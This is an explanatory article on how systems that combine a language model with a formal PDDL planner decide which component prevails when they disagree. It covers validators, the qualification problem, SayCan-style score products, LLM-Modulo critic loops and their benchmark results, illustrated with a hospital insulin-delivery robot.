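# Final Authority When a Language Model and a Formal Planner Disagree

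## Language models, formal planners and the ways they can disagree

In a system that pairs a language model with a formal planner, final authority is the power to decide what the system executes when the two disagree. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue text, and it can propose plans and answer questions in ordinary language. A formal planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches a stated goal, using only an explicit model of the actions. Engineers combine them because the planner reasons exactly but only from what someone has written down, while the language model supplies common sense missing from that description. The designer has to decide which component has final authority. That choice affects the error rate and can also change the goal the system pursues without any responsible person noticing.

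### What a formal planner takes in and gives out

Most planners take problems written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Howe, Knoblock and colleagues (1998) presented it in *PDDL* as the notation for that year's planning competition, and hoped that researchers would build standard problem sets in comparable notations. The language grew with later competitions, though most planners still accept only part of it.

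A PDDL description has two parts. The first is the domain model, which sets out what kinds of facts can hold, what actions exist, what each action requires (its preconditions) and what each changes (its effects). The second part describes one particular problem: the objects present, the facts true at the start, and the goal. For a hospital robot that carries medicines, an engineer might write the action of driving from one place to the next like this:

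```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?r ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?from)
                     (connected ?from ?to)
                     (clear ?to))
  :effect (and (not (at ?r ?from))
               (at ?r ?to)))
```

The names with question marks are slots that the planner fills with objects. The precondition is that the robot is at the starting place, a connection leads from there to the destination, and the destination is clear. The effect removes the fact that the robot is at the starting place and adds the fact that it is at the destination. PDDL marks a removal with the word "not".

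Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Augmented Symbolic Planner for Open-World Task Planning*, give the underlying arithmetic in set notation. A state *s* is the set of facts true at one moment. Every action *a* has a set of preconditions Pre(*a*), a set of facts it adds, Add(*a*), and a set it deletes, Del(*a*). The action is applicable when all its preconditions are in the current state, Pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the state that follows is

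*s′* = (*s* \ Del(*a*)) ∪ Add(*a*).

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to one containing every fact in the goal.

Suppose the robot and the insulin start in the pharmacy, a corridor joins the pharmacy to the ward, and both the corridor and the ward are clear. The domain model also has actions for picking things up and putting them down, and the goal is to have the insulin on the ward. The planner returns four steps: pick up the insulin, drive to the corridor, drive to the ward, and put the insulin down. At the second step, the three preconditions of driving are all in the state, so the planner deletes "robot at pharmacy" and adds "robot at corridor".

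Finding such a sequence can take a long search. Checking an existing one is far simpler, and a separate program called a validator can do it. For each step of the plan, the validator tests the preconditions and applies the effects, then compares the final state with the goal. This shows whether the plan is executable and reaches the goal according to the domain model. The best-known validator is VAL. Howey, Long and Fox (2004) report that it checked several thousand plans at the third International Planning Competition, and that they later extended it to give advice on fixing flawed plans. The domain model and the planner or validator that uses it form the system's formal core.

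### Sound and complete according to what?

Formal planners are attractive because they can guarantee soundness and completeness. A planner or validator is sound if it approves only plans that are correct according to the domain model. A planner is complete if it finds a plan whenever the domain model allows one. Both guarantees are relative to the domain model, which may not match the world. If the domain model leaves out a locked door, a sound validator will approve a plan that runs the robot into it.

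Even a program's match with its own definition of correctness needs careful checking. Howey and colleagues point out that a proof of a planner's soundness depends on how its authors formulated the meaning of PDDL, and different planners may rest on different formulations. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found faulty plans that VAL accepts as correct and correct plans on which it crashes. They defined a valid plan inside a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically, and proved that their own validator implements that definition. This is strong assurance that the validator follows its definition, but it doesn't establish whether the domain model describes the hospital correctly.

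Completeness raises a different difficulty, because a claim that no plan exists is harder to check than a plan. Anyone with a validator can test a plan. According to Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018), in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*, users had to trust a planner blindly when it reported that no plan exists. They proposed a certificate of unsolvability that an independent program can verify efficiently. Such a certificate would show that no sequence of the modelled actions reaches the goal. The proof would not cover actions that the robot could perform but that nobody put in the model.

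In practice, a planner may also return no plan even when one exists. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave three strong classical planners half an hour and 8 GiB of memory for each of 360 tasks, and the best of them solved 234. Running out of time on a task does not show that the task is impossible. The Australian National University's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* warns that some planners do not allow the same object to fill two parameters of one action, which can make a problem unsolvable for a user who does not know about the restriction. A system that treats every failure to return a plan as proof of impossibility will therefore sometimes be wrong, even about the problem as its formal model describes it.

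The goal can be flawed like the rest of the model, because a planner works towards the formula in the problem file, which may capture only part of what the user wanted. Howey and colleagues concede that no planning language can express some goals, because they are political, ambiguous, secret or likely to change. In those cases they leave the planning to people and use VAL to check whatever part of the task the language can express.

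### Why domain models are brittle

In PDDL, the initial state lists the facts that are true, and every fact not on the list is false by definition. Abdulaziz and Lammich build this "closed world" into their definition of a valid plan by adding to each state the negation of every fact it does not contain. The rule keeps the list short, since nobody has to include all the places where a robot is not. But a planner then cannot distinguish a fact that someone checked and found false from a fact that nobody recorded.

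*Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* stresses that, apart from equality, predicates (the words used to state facts in a planning model) have no intrinsic meaning. If "clear" in the action above were replaced everywhere by "p17", the planner would return the same plans. The meaning of "clear" depends on the actions that mention it and on the rule a person or camera program uses to decide when to add it to the list of facts.

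An omission can therefore make the planner reject plans that would work or accept plans that will fail. If the model has a term for a fact but the fact is missing from the list, the planner treats it as false and rules out every action that requires it. If the model has no term for the fact, no action can require it, and the planner ignores it.

Chen and colleagues illustrate both effects with a robot that must heat milk. The milk is in a bottle that cannot go in a microwave, so the robot has to pour it into something else. If the engineer forgets to specify that the robot must pour into something that can hold liquid, the planner may choose a sandwich, and the milk spills onto the table. If the engineer includes that condition but lists no microwave-safe object that can hold liquid, the planner finds no plan, even if there are suitable bowls in the cupboard.

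A careful engineer could add the missing condition and the missing bowl. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that such repairs never end, and called this the qualification problem. His *Epistemological Problems of Artificial Intelligence* (1977) starts from the rule that if people get into a boat on one shore, the boat moves to another shore, and they get out, then they are on the other shore. The rule is too rigid to be true, because the boat may leak or have no oars. One can add those conditions, but a critic will always think of another. The rule needs a clause saying that the boat can cross *unless something prevents it*, with no fixed list of the things that might.

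A second McCarthy paper, *Circumscription*, makes the same point through an imaginary person who hears the old puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals crossing a river in a rowboat for two. The person proposes walking to a bridge, since the puzzle does not rule one out. When the puzzle-setter rules out bridges, he proposes a helicopter. When he is told the official solution, he objects that the boat might have a leak, and then that a sea monster might swallow it. The description excludes neither extra ways across nor extra obstacles, and no reasonable amount of further description would exclude them all.

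McCarthy proposed to remedy this with a rule of conjecture that he called circumscription. The reasoner assumes that the only things preventing an action are those whose existence follows from the facts at hand. If nothing in those facts implies missing oars, the reasoner concludes that the boat is usable. It must withdraw that conclusion if it learns of a leak, whereas in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels a conclusion already proved. Some people had suggested handling bridges and sea monsters with probabilities instead. McCarthy replied that people settle on the normal reading of a situation before such possibilities occur to them, so they have nothing yet to assign a probability to.

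PDDL makes a similar assumption, which the planner cannot revise. The objects in the file are assumed to be the only ones that exist, and the preconditions in the file are assumed to cover everything that can go wrong. McCarthy noted that such a convention is harmless in a puzzle, where everybody accepts that the statement is complete, but that beside a real river one should treat the result as a hypothesis. A formal planner treats its description of a hospital as complete, just as it would a puzzle's.

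### What a language model adds

The knowledge missing from a domain model is often ordinary, such as that paper cups are light and that milk does not stay in sandwiches. Text on the internet is full of such facts. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes language models as approximate knowledge sources that can suggest candidate plans, fill in incomplete specifications and help experts write domain models. When a difficulty arises that no engineer foresaw, a language model can identify it. In McCarthy's terms, it can suggest what "something" might prevent the boat from crossing.

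A language model gives neither of the formal planner's guarantees. Its plan may contain a step whose preconditions do not hold, and it may fail to find a plan that exists. This is true even of recent models that score well on planning tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set, more than any of the classical planners they tested, but the researchers still ran every plan through the validator VAL and discarded the ones that failed.

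Kambhampati and colleagues also distinguish general knowledge about how people do a thing from the ability to assemble that knowledge into steps that do not interfere with one another. A wedding plan can look excellent to a reader who doesn't have to carry it out, even if its steps conflict. They argue that external checkers guarantee soundness, while completeness, when a language model supplies the candidates, depends on whether it ever proposes a plan that works. A language model can also produce a sensible-sounding objection to a good plan, and its fluency is not evidence that the objection is true.

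### Two disputes in a hospital

The hospital robot gives both components a chance to be right. Its task is still to take insulin from the pharmacy to the ward.

In dispute A, someone has dropped a paper cup in the corridor, which is the robot's only way to the ward. In the domain model, driving into the corridor requires the fact "corridor clear". The robot's camera program adds this to the list of true facts only when it detects nothing on the floor, so the fact is missing and counts as false. No action in the domain model removes rubbish or steers round it. The planner therefore reports that no plan exists. This is correct for the domain model, and a checker would accept a certificate of unsolvability. The language model, given a description of the scene, outputs an instruction to drive round the cup.

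This case is harder than it looks, though most people would side with the language model. If a hospital bed stood across the corridor instead, the list would lack the same fact, and the planner's answer would be right. The cup may also be lying in a slippery puddle that the description left out.

In dispute B the corridor is clear, and the robot can leave the insulin in two places on the ward, on a refrigerator shelf or on a trolley next to a hot radiator. A planner that looks for the shortest plan chooses the trolley, because using the shelf means opening a door first. The validator accepts this plan because every step is executable and the insulin ends up on the ward. The language model objects that insulin spoils in the heat. The domain model does not represent temperature, so the only difference between the two surfaces for the planner is the extra step needed to use the shelf.

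Adding a word for "cold" would not be enough, because under the update rule for states, a fact stays true until some action deletes it. In the model, insulin that left the pharmacy cold would still be cold after a week beside the radiator, unless someone also wrote that leaving it there makes it warm. The frame problem is the difficulty of stating what an event leaves unchanged, and McCarthy suspected that it might be a special case of the qualification problem. PDDL handles the frame problem by assuming that nothing changes except the facts listed in an action's effects.

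The language model could be wrong in dispute B as well. Perhaps a nurse is waiting at the trolley to give the dose at once, and the refrigerator would only cause a delay.

### Kinds of disagreement

Disagreements between the two components fall into four kinds, depending on what each of them has put forward.

| Disagreement | Formal core | Language model | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proposed plan is rejected | Finds a fault in the plan | Proposed the plan | The plan drives to the ward before picking up the insulin |
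| An approved plan is objected to | Returns or approves a valid plan | Gives a reason against it | Dispute B, the warm trolley |
| No plan found, but one offered | Reports no plan | Offers a plan | Dispute A, the paper cup |
| The goal or the model is in dispute | Uses the specification as written | Suggests a different one | Whether "clear" should mean empty or passable |

When a validator rejects a plan that omits picking up the insulin, the language model has clearly made a mistake, because the robot must hold an object before putting it down. The validator can also identify the step that failed. But a rejection can equally result from a gap in the formal model. If the designer had asked the language model for a plan first and then sent it to the validator, dispute A would have appeared as a rejected proposal. The language model would have proposed driving round the cup, and the validator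 would have rejected the plan because the formal model contains no such action. The kind of disagreement an engineer sees therefore depends partly on which component the system consults first.

Whichever component decides, it can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval is the acceptance of a plan that is in fact invalid or unwanted, such as one that leaves the insulin to spoil. A false rejection is the refusal of a plan that is in fact valid and wanted, such as one that goes round a harmless cup. Either can happen even when the component works correctly, as in dispute B, where the validator makes no error but gives a false approval.

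Asking why disputes A and B arose turns both into disputes about the specification. A becomes a question of what "clear" should require, and B of whether "insulin on the ward" was the real goal or shorthand for "insulin on the ward and fit to use". No planner or validator can answer either question, because each takes the specification as given. The language model can suggest an answer, but it has no privileged information about what the hospital intended, so somebody still has to decide whose version the robot will act on.

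### Who decides

Designers have tried several ways of assigning final authority. Under a soft combination, the system executes the action with the best joint score from both components, so neither decides alone. Under a hard veto, a plan that fails the formal check never runs, whatever the language model outputs, so the robot waits in front of the cup. In language-model criticism, the language model acts as a critic that evaluates a proposed plan and reports faults. If its objections are binding, it can stop the delivery to the trolley even after the validator has approved it. In domain repair, the language model edits the domain model so that plans succeed or fail in it as they should, and the planner then searches again. Escalation passes an unresolved disagreement to a person, such as a nurse who has a minute to look down the corridor.

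## Multiplying the two components' scores

Designers usually build a soft combination by having each component score every available action and then multiplying the two scores. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) made this method well known with SayCan, a system that lets a robot carry out everyday requests in an office kitchen.

SayCan has no formal planner or domain model. In place of preconditions, it uses a learned estimate of how likely an action is to succeed. Unlike a precondition, which either holds or fails, the estimate can take any value from 0 to 1, so someone has to choose a cutoff, though multiplying the two components' scores appears to avoid that choice.

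### How SayCan chooses an action

The robot has a fixed list of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the apple". When a person gives an instruction, SayCan uses the language model to score these skills rather than to write a plan freely. A skill's usefulness score is the probability that the language model assigns to its description as the next step in the reply. Its feasibility score comes from a second learned program, the value function, which uses the robot's camera image to estimate the probability that the skill would succeed from the present state. SayCan multiplies the two scores, and the robot executes the skill with the highest product. SayCan then adds that skill's description to the language model's prompt and repeats the cycle until "done" has the highest product.

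With *i* for the instruction, *s* for the state and *ℓ* for the description of a skill, the rule is

P(progress | *i*, *s*, *ℓ*) ∝ P(success | *s*, *ℓ*) × P(*ℓ* | *i*).

The formula assumes that a skill that fails makes no progress, and that a skill that succeeds makes progress with probability P(*ℓ* | *i*). The second is an independence assumption. Because P(*ℓ* | *i*) does not include the state, whether a skill is the right one is assumed to depend only on the instruction and the steps already taken. Ahn and colleagues give a counterexample in which someone asks for an apple, and the right next skill depends on whether the robot is already holding one. The language model never receives the camera image, so the feasibility score has to make up for whatever the language model misses.

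The engineers trained the value functions by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The reward was 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, and in theory the learned value then equals the probability of success. In practice the values needed rescaling. For picking things up, the raw value *v* rarely left the range from 0.2 to 0.5, so the engineers used

feasibility = (*v* − 0.2) / (0.5 − 0.2), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

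Normalisation gives SayCan's graded rule a cut-off. A raw value of 0.35 becomes 0.5, but a raw value of 0.2 or less becomes 0, which makes the product 0 whatever the language model's score.

The other skills are scored more simply. The feasibility score for driving somewhere depends on the distance, on a scale from 0 to 100 metres, so destinations within one kitchen should get nearly the same score. Putting an object down always scores 1, because the engineers found that the language model already puts this step after picking something up. Ending the task always scores 0.1, so that the robot stops when no other skill is feasible.

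That last constant affects how readily the robot stops. Suppose the usefulness of "done" is 0.5, and the best remaining skill has usefulness 0.3 and feasibility 0.2. With the constant at 0.1, "done" scores 0.05 and the skill scores 0.06, so the robot carries on. If the constant were 0.2, "done" would score 0.10 and the robot would stop.

### Results with and without the feasibility score

Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions, ranging from "let go of the coke can" to requests that need ten or more steps. Three people judged each plan, and it counted as correct if two of them approved it. Using Google's language model PaLM and multiplying usefulness by feasibility, the robot produced correct plans for 84% of the instructions. The figure fell to 67% when the robot ignored feasibility and chose the skill with the highest usefulness score. It was 74% when the language model wrote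 freely and a program matched each step to the nearest skill.

Much of the gain came from the 11 instructions that tested whether the robot considered its surroundings, for example by starting the same task at different stages of completion. Multiplying the scores gave seven correct plans on these instructions, while using the usefulness score alone gave two. On 15 requests that spelled out what to do, both methods scored 93%. The feasibility score thus helped most where the right step depended on the state, although 11 instructions are too few to measure the effect precisely. The researchers attributed 65% of the remaining errors to the language model and 35% to the feasibility scores. In long tasks, most failures came from stopping too early, even though the factor of 0.1 counted against "done".

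### Multiplying token by token

SayCan has to score every skill on its list at every step, and it can never choose an action outside the list. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, removed both limits by applying the product to tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. For a command made of tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, the score is

P(command | *s*, *i*) ∝ ∏ₖ P_LM(*w*ₖ | *w*₁…*w*ₖ₋₁, *i*) × P_G(*w*₁…*w*ₖ | *s*).

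P_LM is the language model's probability for the next token. P_G is a grounding score, the grounding model's rating of how well the command so far, even if unfinished, fits the physical situation. After "pick up the", the token "apple" gets a high grounding score only when the robot can pick up an apple.

Huang and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that the instruction and the state are independent, that they remain independent once the command is known, and that all commands are equally likely beforehand. The first assumption is doubtful in a kitchen, where people ask for a sponge because something has spilled. The third removes a term that would have corrected for how common a phrase is in general, so familiar wording has an advantage.

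The designer can multiply in further scores. In simulated packing tasks, Huang and colleagues added a safety score based on whether a command contains the word "red" or "knife", since red boxes and knives stood for hazards. Commands with either word get a tiny value, ε, and all others get a value near 1. A preference score gives 0.5 to commands that mention an object the user likes and 0.1 to the rest, so mentioning a liked object makes a command's combined score five times as high, other scores being equal.

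Success on the packing tasks rose from 11% for the language model alone to 79%. The language model alone had no grounding scores, so the comparison does not isolate the safety score's contribution. In the hardest mazes, success rose from 54% to 88% when the system kept several partial commands as candidates. In a direct comparison, that version succeeded on 60% of tasks and SayCan on 64%, but SayCan processed about 26 times as many tokens.

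In a real kitchen, the researchers used an object detector as the grounding model and found that it worked best when they restricted its influence. They prompted the language model to write a left bracket where joint scoring should begin and a right bracket where it should end. For ambiguous requests such as "bring me a fruit", 58% of plans were correct, compared with 33% for SayCan. Scoring inside the brackets is still a soft combination, but the language model's output determines when the detector affects the plan.

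### The same scores, three different actions

The paper cup in the hospital corridor gives a simple case for comparing rules. Suppose the robot has three options, with these scores:

| Action | Usefulness | Feasibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Ask for help | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |

Multiplying the scores selects "wait". Another designer might discard every action whose feasibility is below a cut-off, then choose the remaining action that the language model ranks highest. A cut-off of 0.05 removes nothing, so the robot drives through. A cut-off of 0.2 removes driving through, so the robot asks for help. A cut-off of 0.5 leaves only waiting. The scores are the same in every case, so the differences in behaviour come from the rule for combining them.

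A designer can also weight the product by raising feasibility to a power β before multiplying. A β below 1 makes feasibility count for less. With these numbers, the robot drives through if β is below about 0.89 and waits if it is above. Asking for help is second best on both scores, and one of the other two options beats it at every β. A hospital that wants its robot to call someone when the components disagree would need a cut-off or a separate rule in this case, because changing β won't produce that behaviour.

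The combination rule therefore builds in a judgment about how bold the robot should be, which a hospital manager would not see from reading only the goal and the list of actions. The rule also does not make the robot reconsider, so if the corridor and the scores stay the same, the robot will wait again.

### How the balance shifts

In the table, "wait" has the highest product by a narrow margin. If the value function had put the feasibility of driving through at 0.13 instead of 0.10, its product would have been 0.091 and the robot would have driven. Such a small difference matters because few of these scores are calibrated. A calibrated score matches the observed frequency, so actions with a feasibility of 0.7 succeed about 70% of the time. SayCan's engineers chose their scaling constants by trial, and a different range for *v* would have changed which skills were chosen.

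The language model's score is no more reliable. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) tested models on texts whose numbers indicate how likely each answer should be, and found that all of them were poorly calibrated and usually did worse than simple baselines. Those models are now old and the task was narrow. A more basic problem is that the probability of a text differs from the usefulness of the action it describes. Ahn and colleagues report that misspellings and a wrong "a" or "an" could distort the scores, and that a prompt with only apple examples would skew the score for apples. Unless the designer corrects for length, longer descriptions also tend to score lower, because their probability is a product over more tokens.

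The result also depends on how much the scores differ. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a planner that multiplied usefulness by geometric feasibility. The raw language-model scores had a "winner-takes-all effect", so the planner passed over highly feasible skills whose log-probability was only slightly lower. The remedy was a coefficient that flattens the scores. In the corridor example, squaring the usefulness scores makes "drive through" win easily, and taking their square roots makes "wait" win easily, although both changes preserve the language model's ranking.

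*ConceptBot* (2025) asks the language model the same question several times and scores each action by the share of replies that name it, rather than by token probabilities. It multiplies this share by a feasibility score. The feasibility score is itself a product, combining how confidently the camera program detects the object and its destination with whether the object fits the gripper. An action that no reply names scores zero, so the language model can exclude it. The system also runs the language model at temperature zero, which favours the most likely continuation, so the replies will tend to agree. If they are all the same, only one action is left to score for feasibility.

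### Outweighing a safety concern

A low safety score reduces an action's product but doesn't rule the action out. If a dangerous action has a safety score of 0.01 and its rivals score 1, it still wins if the product of its other scores is more than 100 times the best rival's. Language-model probabilities can easily differ by that much. Huang and colleagues introduced their safety score to enforce hard constraints, but they kept ε above zero so that the joint probability would not collapse. If ε were 0.001, a command to pick up the knife with a language-model probability of 0.9 would beat a safe command with a probability of 0.0005, other things being equal. Their rule also tests for particular words, so a command that called the knife a "blade" would escape the penalty.

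When the two scores are multiplied, only a score of exactly zero rules out an action regardless of the other score. *CAPE* (2022) reimplemented SayCan for a simulated household and replaced the learned feasibility score with precondition checks that were always right. If such a check returns only 0 or 1, this small change gives the formal side a veto, and the language model ranks the remaining actions.

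### Why easy actions win

Waiting, stopping and putting something down are almost always feasible, so they get high feasibility scores even when somebody needs the robot to do something difficult. Multiplying the two components' scores therefore favors these actions, and extra checks can add to the bias. If picking up a vial depends on three detection scores of 0.8 each, its feasibility is 0.51 even when nothing has gone wrong. Waiting involves no objects to detect, so its score isn't reduced this way.

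The same thing happens when a system scores whole plans. *Instruction-Augmented Long-Horizon Planning* (2025) multiplies the success probabilities of all the steps in a sequence, which lets the system detect when a promising first step leads to an impossible third one. But a plan with ten steps at 0.95 each scores 0.60, while a plan with two steps at 0.8 each scores 0.64. The short plan is slightly more likely to finish, so the system will choose it even if the long plan would do the job much better, unless the usefulness score makes up the difference.

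*SayCanPay* (Hazra, Zuidberg Dos Martires and De Raedt, 2023) added a third factor, an estimate of how much an action contributes to reaching the goal. It also divided the logarithm of a plan's score by the plan's length when comparing plans. In a grid world where an agent fetches objects from locked rooms, the language model Vicuna reached the goal in 62 of 100 tasks when it chose one action at a time by usefulness alone. Adding feasibility raised this to 81, and adding the third factor raised it to 88.

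### The case for graded scores

Defenders of the product can reply that learned feasibility scores are only estimates, and that a veto based on a bad one discards good actions. Suppose the right action has a usefulness of 0.9 but the value function wrongly puts its feasibility at 0.15, and the only alternative has a usefulness of 0.05 and a feasibility of 0.9. Multiplying the scores still ranks the right action first, by 0.135 to 0.045, whereas a feasibility cut-off of 0.2 would have removed it. Such cases are plausible, since more than a third of SayCan's errors were traced to feasibility scores.

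This reply holds for moderate errors, but when the feasibility score is badly wrong, multiplying by it is almost as bad as a veto. Hazra and colleagues trained their feasibility model on expert plans, then tested it on putting blocks in bowls, with new colours and more objects than in training. The language model Flan-T5 succeeded in 94 of 100 tasks when it chose one action at a time by its own scores, but in only 26 when those scores were multiplied by the feasibility score.

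On familiar versions of the same task, it had succeeded in 96 of 100 with or without the feasibility score, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the problem. The effect varied, and in the unfamiliar grid worlds the feasibility score raised Flan-T5 from 1 success to 28. Graded scores are a sensible way to use an uncertain estimate, provided the estimate becomes less extreme in new situations, and this one evidently did not.

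### Products, weights and cut-offs compared

Recent systems often mix the two approaches. *Semantic-Geometric Task Representations for Bimanual Manipulation from Human Demonstrations* (2026) ranks actions for a two-armed robot by multiplying the probability of an action and object by a score for the predicted movement. Before the robot moves, a separate check tests whether the top-ranked action is within the robot's workspace. If it isn't, the planner has to choose again.

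Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, took such a mixture apart to find out which pieces help. In their system one model drafts several candidates, and hard checks remove every candidate that fails. The system scores the survivors by

*S*(*a*) = Σ *w*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ(*a*),

where each *p*ᵥ is a score between 0 and 1 and each *w*ᵥ is its weight. This is the logarithm of a weighted product. Another language model sets the weights for each task, and safety scores carry an additional penalty. The researchers compared this with equal weights, with weights fitted to data, and with choosing by a single score.

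The robot-planning experiment used 15 simulated scenes with 12 candidate plans each, and counted a plan as good if it reached the goal without endangering fragile objects. With the main drafting model, a random choice among the plans that passed the hard checks was good in 73% of scenes, and the first plan drafted was good in 80%. Every method that used a score for whether the plan met the actions' preconditions reached 87%. Equal weights matched the chosen weights with all four drafting models. Ranking by the precondition score alone matched the full system with three of the models and beat it with the fourth, by 87% to 73%.

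Each scene is worth almost seven percentage points, and a symbolic program judged the plans without any physical robot. But the finding about weights recurred in 150 programming problems, where equal weights performed similarly to the full system and the share of tests passed worked better alone than combined with weaker scores. Across their four kinds of task, Ramesh and Huang attribute the gains to hard checks combined with comparing candidates. In an early experiment, they also found that smoothness, a plausible score, was misleading, because smoother robot movements gave the controller less time to settle and were more dangerous.

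These results seem to conflict with the corridor example, where a small change of weight replaces waiting with driving. Ramesh and Huang say new weights rarely changed the winner because the candidates left after the hard checks had nearly equal scores. In the corridor, the three options are far apart and the two components rank them in opposite orders. Weights matter most in that situation, which will seldom arise in a benchmark whose surviving candidates resemble one another. The comparison also leaves out SayCan's rule, a plain product with no hard checks. It therefore supports adding reliable checks to a product, but it doesn't measure what a product does alone when the components disagree.

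## Giving the formal check a veto

The best-known design with a hard veto is LLM-Modulo, which Kambhampati and colleagues proposed in 2024. The language model only generates suggestions, and a set of separate critics determines which ones the system outputs.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

The loop starts from a description of the task and runs as follows:

1. The language model writes a candidate plan.
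2. Translation programs, which may themselves be language models, convert the plan into the notation that each critic reads.
3. Each critic accepts the plan or reports faults.
4. If every hard critic accepts the plan, the loop returns it and ends.
5. Otherwise a controller pools the faults into a new prompt, and the language model tries again.
6. If the loop reaches its limit on rounds, it ends without a plan.

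A critic's report can be a bare "no", one fault or a full list of faults, and some critics can suggest a replacement for part of the plan. The controller may pass these reports on unchanged or summarise them. It may also prompt the language model for a different sort of plan, so that the model doesn't keep repeating the same few ideas.

People stay outside the loop. An expert helps write the domain model once per domain, and a user helps complete the task description once per problem. One reason, given by Kambhampati (2024) in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, is that someone who knows the right answer and keeps prompting the language model may steer it there without noticing. The horse Clever Hans similarly seemed to do arithmetic by reacting to his questioner. A correct plan reached this way would be the person's achievement, and the method would fail when nobody knew the answer.

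### Hard critics and soft critics

Hard critics test correctness. For a PDDL task, the main one can be the validator VAL, and others might check timing, budget or resource use. A simulator can also be a hard critic. Soft critics judge things such as style, a user's preferences, or whether people watching a robot would understand what it is doing.

A language model may serve as a soft critic but not as a hard one, because language models accept some faulty plans and reject some good ones. A soft critic's feedback can go into the next prompt, but only the hard critics decide whether a plan is valid. Each hard critic has a veto, and a plan that all of them accept counts as a valid solution even if a soft critic objects.

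### What the loop guarantees

Let *A*ᵢ be the set of plans that hard critic *i* accepts. With *n* hard critics, the loop returns only plans in

*A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ.

If every critic is sound for its own constraint, every plan the loop approves satisfies all the constraints, whichever language model proposed it. Adding a critic can only shrink the set of approved plans, so it may prevent false approvals or add false rejections, but it cannot do the reverse.

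Soundness is a weaker property than the name suggests. The definition in *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (2026) restricts only which plans a verifier accepts, so a verifier that rejected every plan would be sound.

Completeness still depends on what the language model proposes, and here the model has only a limited number of rounds. The translation in step 2 is also a weak point, because if a translation program changes the plan, the critics approve the changed version. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest checking the syntax of translations, but a syntactically correct translation can still describe a different plan.

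Kambhampati and colleagues compare the critics' approval to the "no objection" certificates used in NASA mission planning, where each specialist clears a plan from one point of view. A plan that every specialist has cleared may still have a fault outside all their fields.

### Results from 2023 and 2024

In the first experiments, in 2023, GPT-4 was the strongest model tested and VAL was the critic. In Blocks World, where the task is to rearrange blocks into given stacks, the loop solved 82% of problems within 15 rounds. In Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages, it solved 70%. On a version of Blocks World with misleading names for the actions and objects, it solved only about 10%. The new names did not affect VAL's checks, but the language model rarely proposed a plan that worked. On problems it did not solve, the loop returned no plan, whereas a language model on its own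 would have returned a wrong one.

GPT-4 solved about a third of Blocks World problems in a single attempt. Fifteen independent attempts at that success rate would solve more than 99% of them, so 82% is lower than expected from repetition alone. The failures must have been concentrated in problems that GPT-4 kept getting wrong, even with VAL's fault reports in the prompt.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) then tested the loop on four scheduling tasks written in ordinary language, with a limit of ten rounds. The table gives the share of problems each model solved alone and inside the loop.

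| Task | Problems | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o in loop | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet in loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 8.3% | 23.9% | 4.4% | 25.0% |
| Trip planning | 1,600 | 3.4% | 40.0% | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Meeting planning | 1,000 | 49.1% | 59.8% | 57.1% | 69.5% |
| Calendar scheduling | 1,000 | 56.1% | 83.3% | 72.9% | 88.8% |

The last three tasks come from a benchmark called Natural Plan. The loop helped both models on all four tasks, but it left many problems unsolved. On trips with ten cities, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 15 of 200 problems with the loop and 8 without it.

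Gundawar and colleagues used the benchmarks' own evaluation code as critics, so a plan that satisfied the critics had already met much of the standard for a correct answer. The figures mainly measure how often the language model found such a plan in ten tries, and they do not test whether the critics had the right standard. In meeting planning, the aim is to see as many friends as possible, but the only critic besides the format check tests whether each meeting is feasible. As described, it would accept a schedule that included only one friend when there was time for five.

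In calendar scheduling, the smaller model GPT-4o-mini also did worse when the feedback said only that a time did not work than when it named the clash. Reporting only the first fault worked about as well as reporting them all. Asking for several candidates in each round raised the success rate from 61.6% to 87.4%.

On TravelPlanner, deleting rejected accommodation from later prompts raised GPT-4o's score from 21.1% to 36.1%. This stops the language model from repeating a mistake, but it also makes every rejection permanent, including any that a critic gets wrong.

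### Better proposals and the same veto

A better language model makes the loop succeed more often without changing the guarantee. In 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* that, without a verifier, it solved 97.8% of the standard Blocks World problems, 52.8% when the names were misleading, and 37.3% when they were random strings. It solved 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps.

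Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 problems impossible by adding an unsatisfiable condition to the goal. The model recognised 27 of them and wrote a full plan for 54. A validator would reject all 54 plans, but the loop would keep requesting new ones until it reached its limit. The user would then not know whether the task was impossible or the language model had merely failed to solve it.

The classical planner Fast Downward solved all the standard problems in about 0.12 seconds each, while o1-preview took about 40 seconds each. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a planner can be far more efficient on problems it can solve. They argue for the loop because some tasks can't be fully expressed in any planner's language, but separate critics can still check different aspects of them. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which outscored the classical planners in a more recent test, produced faulty plans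 that VAL had to remove.

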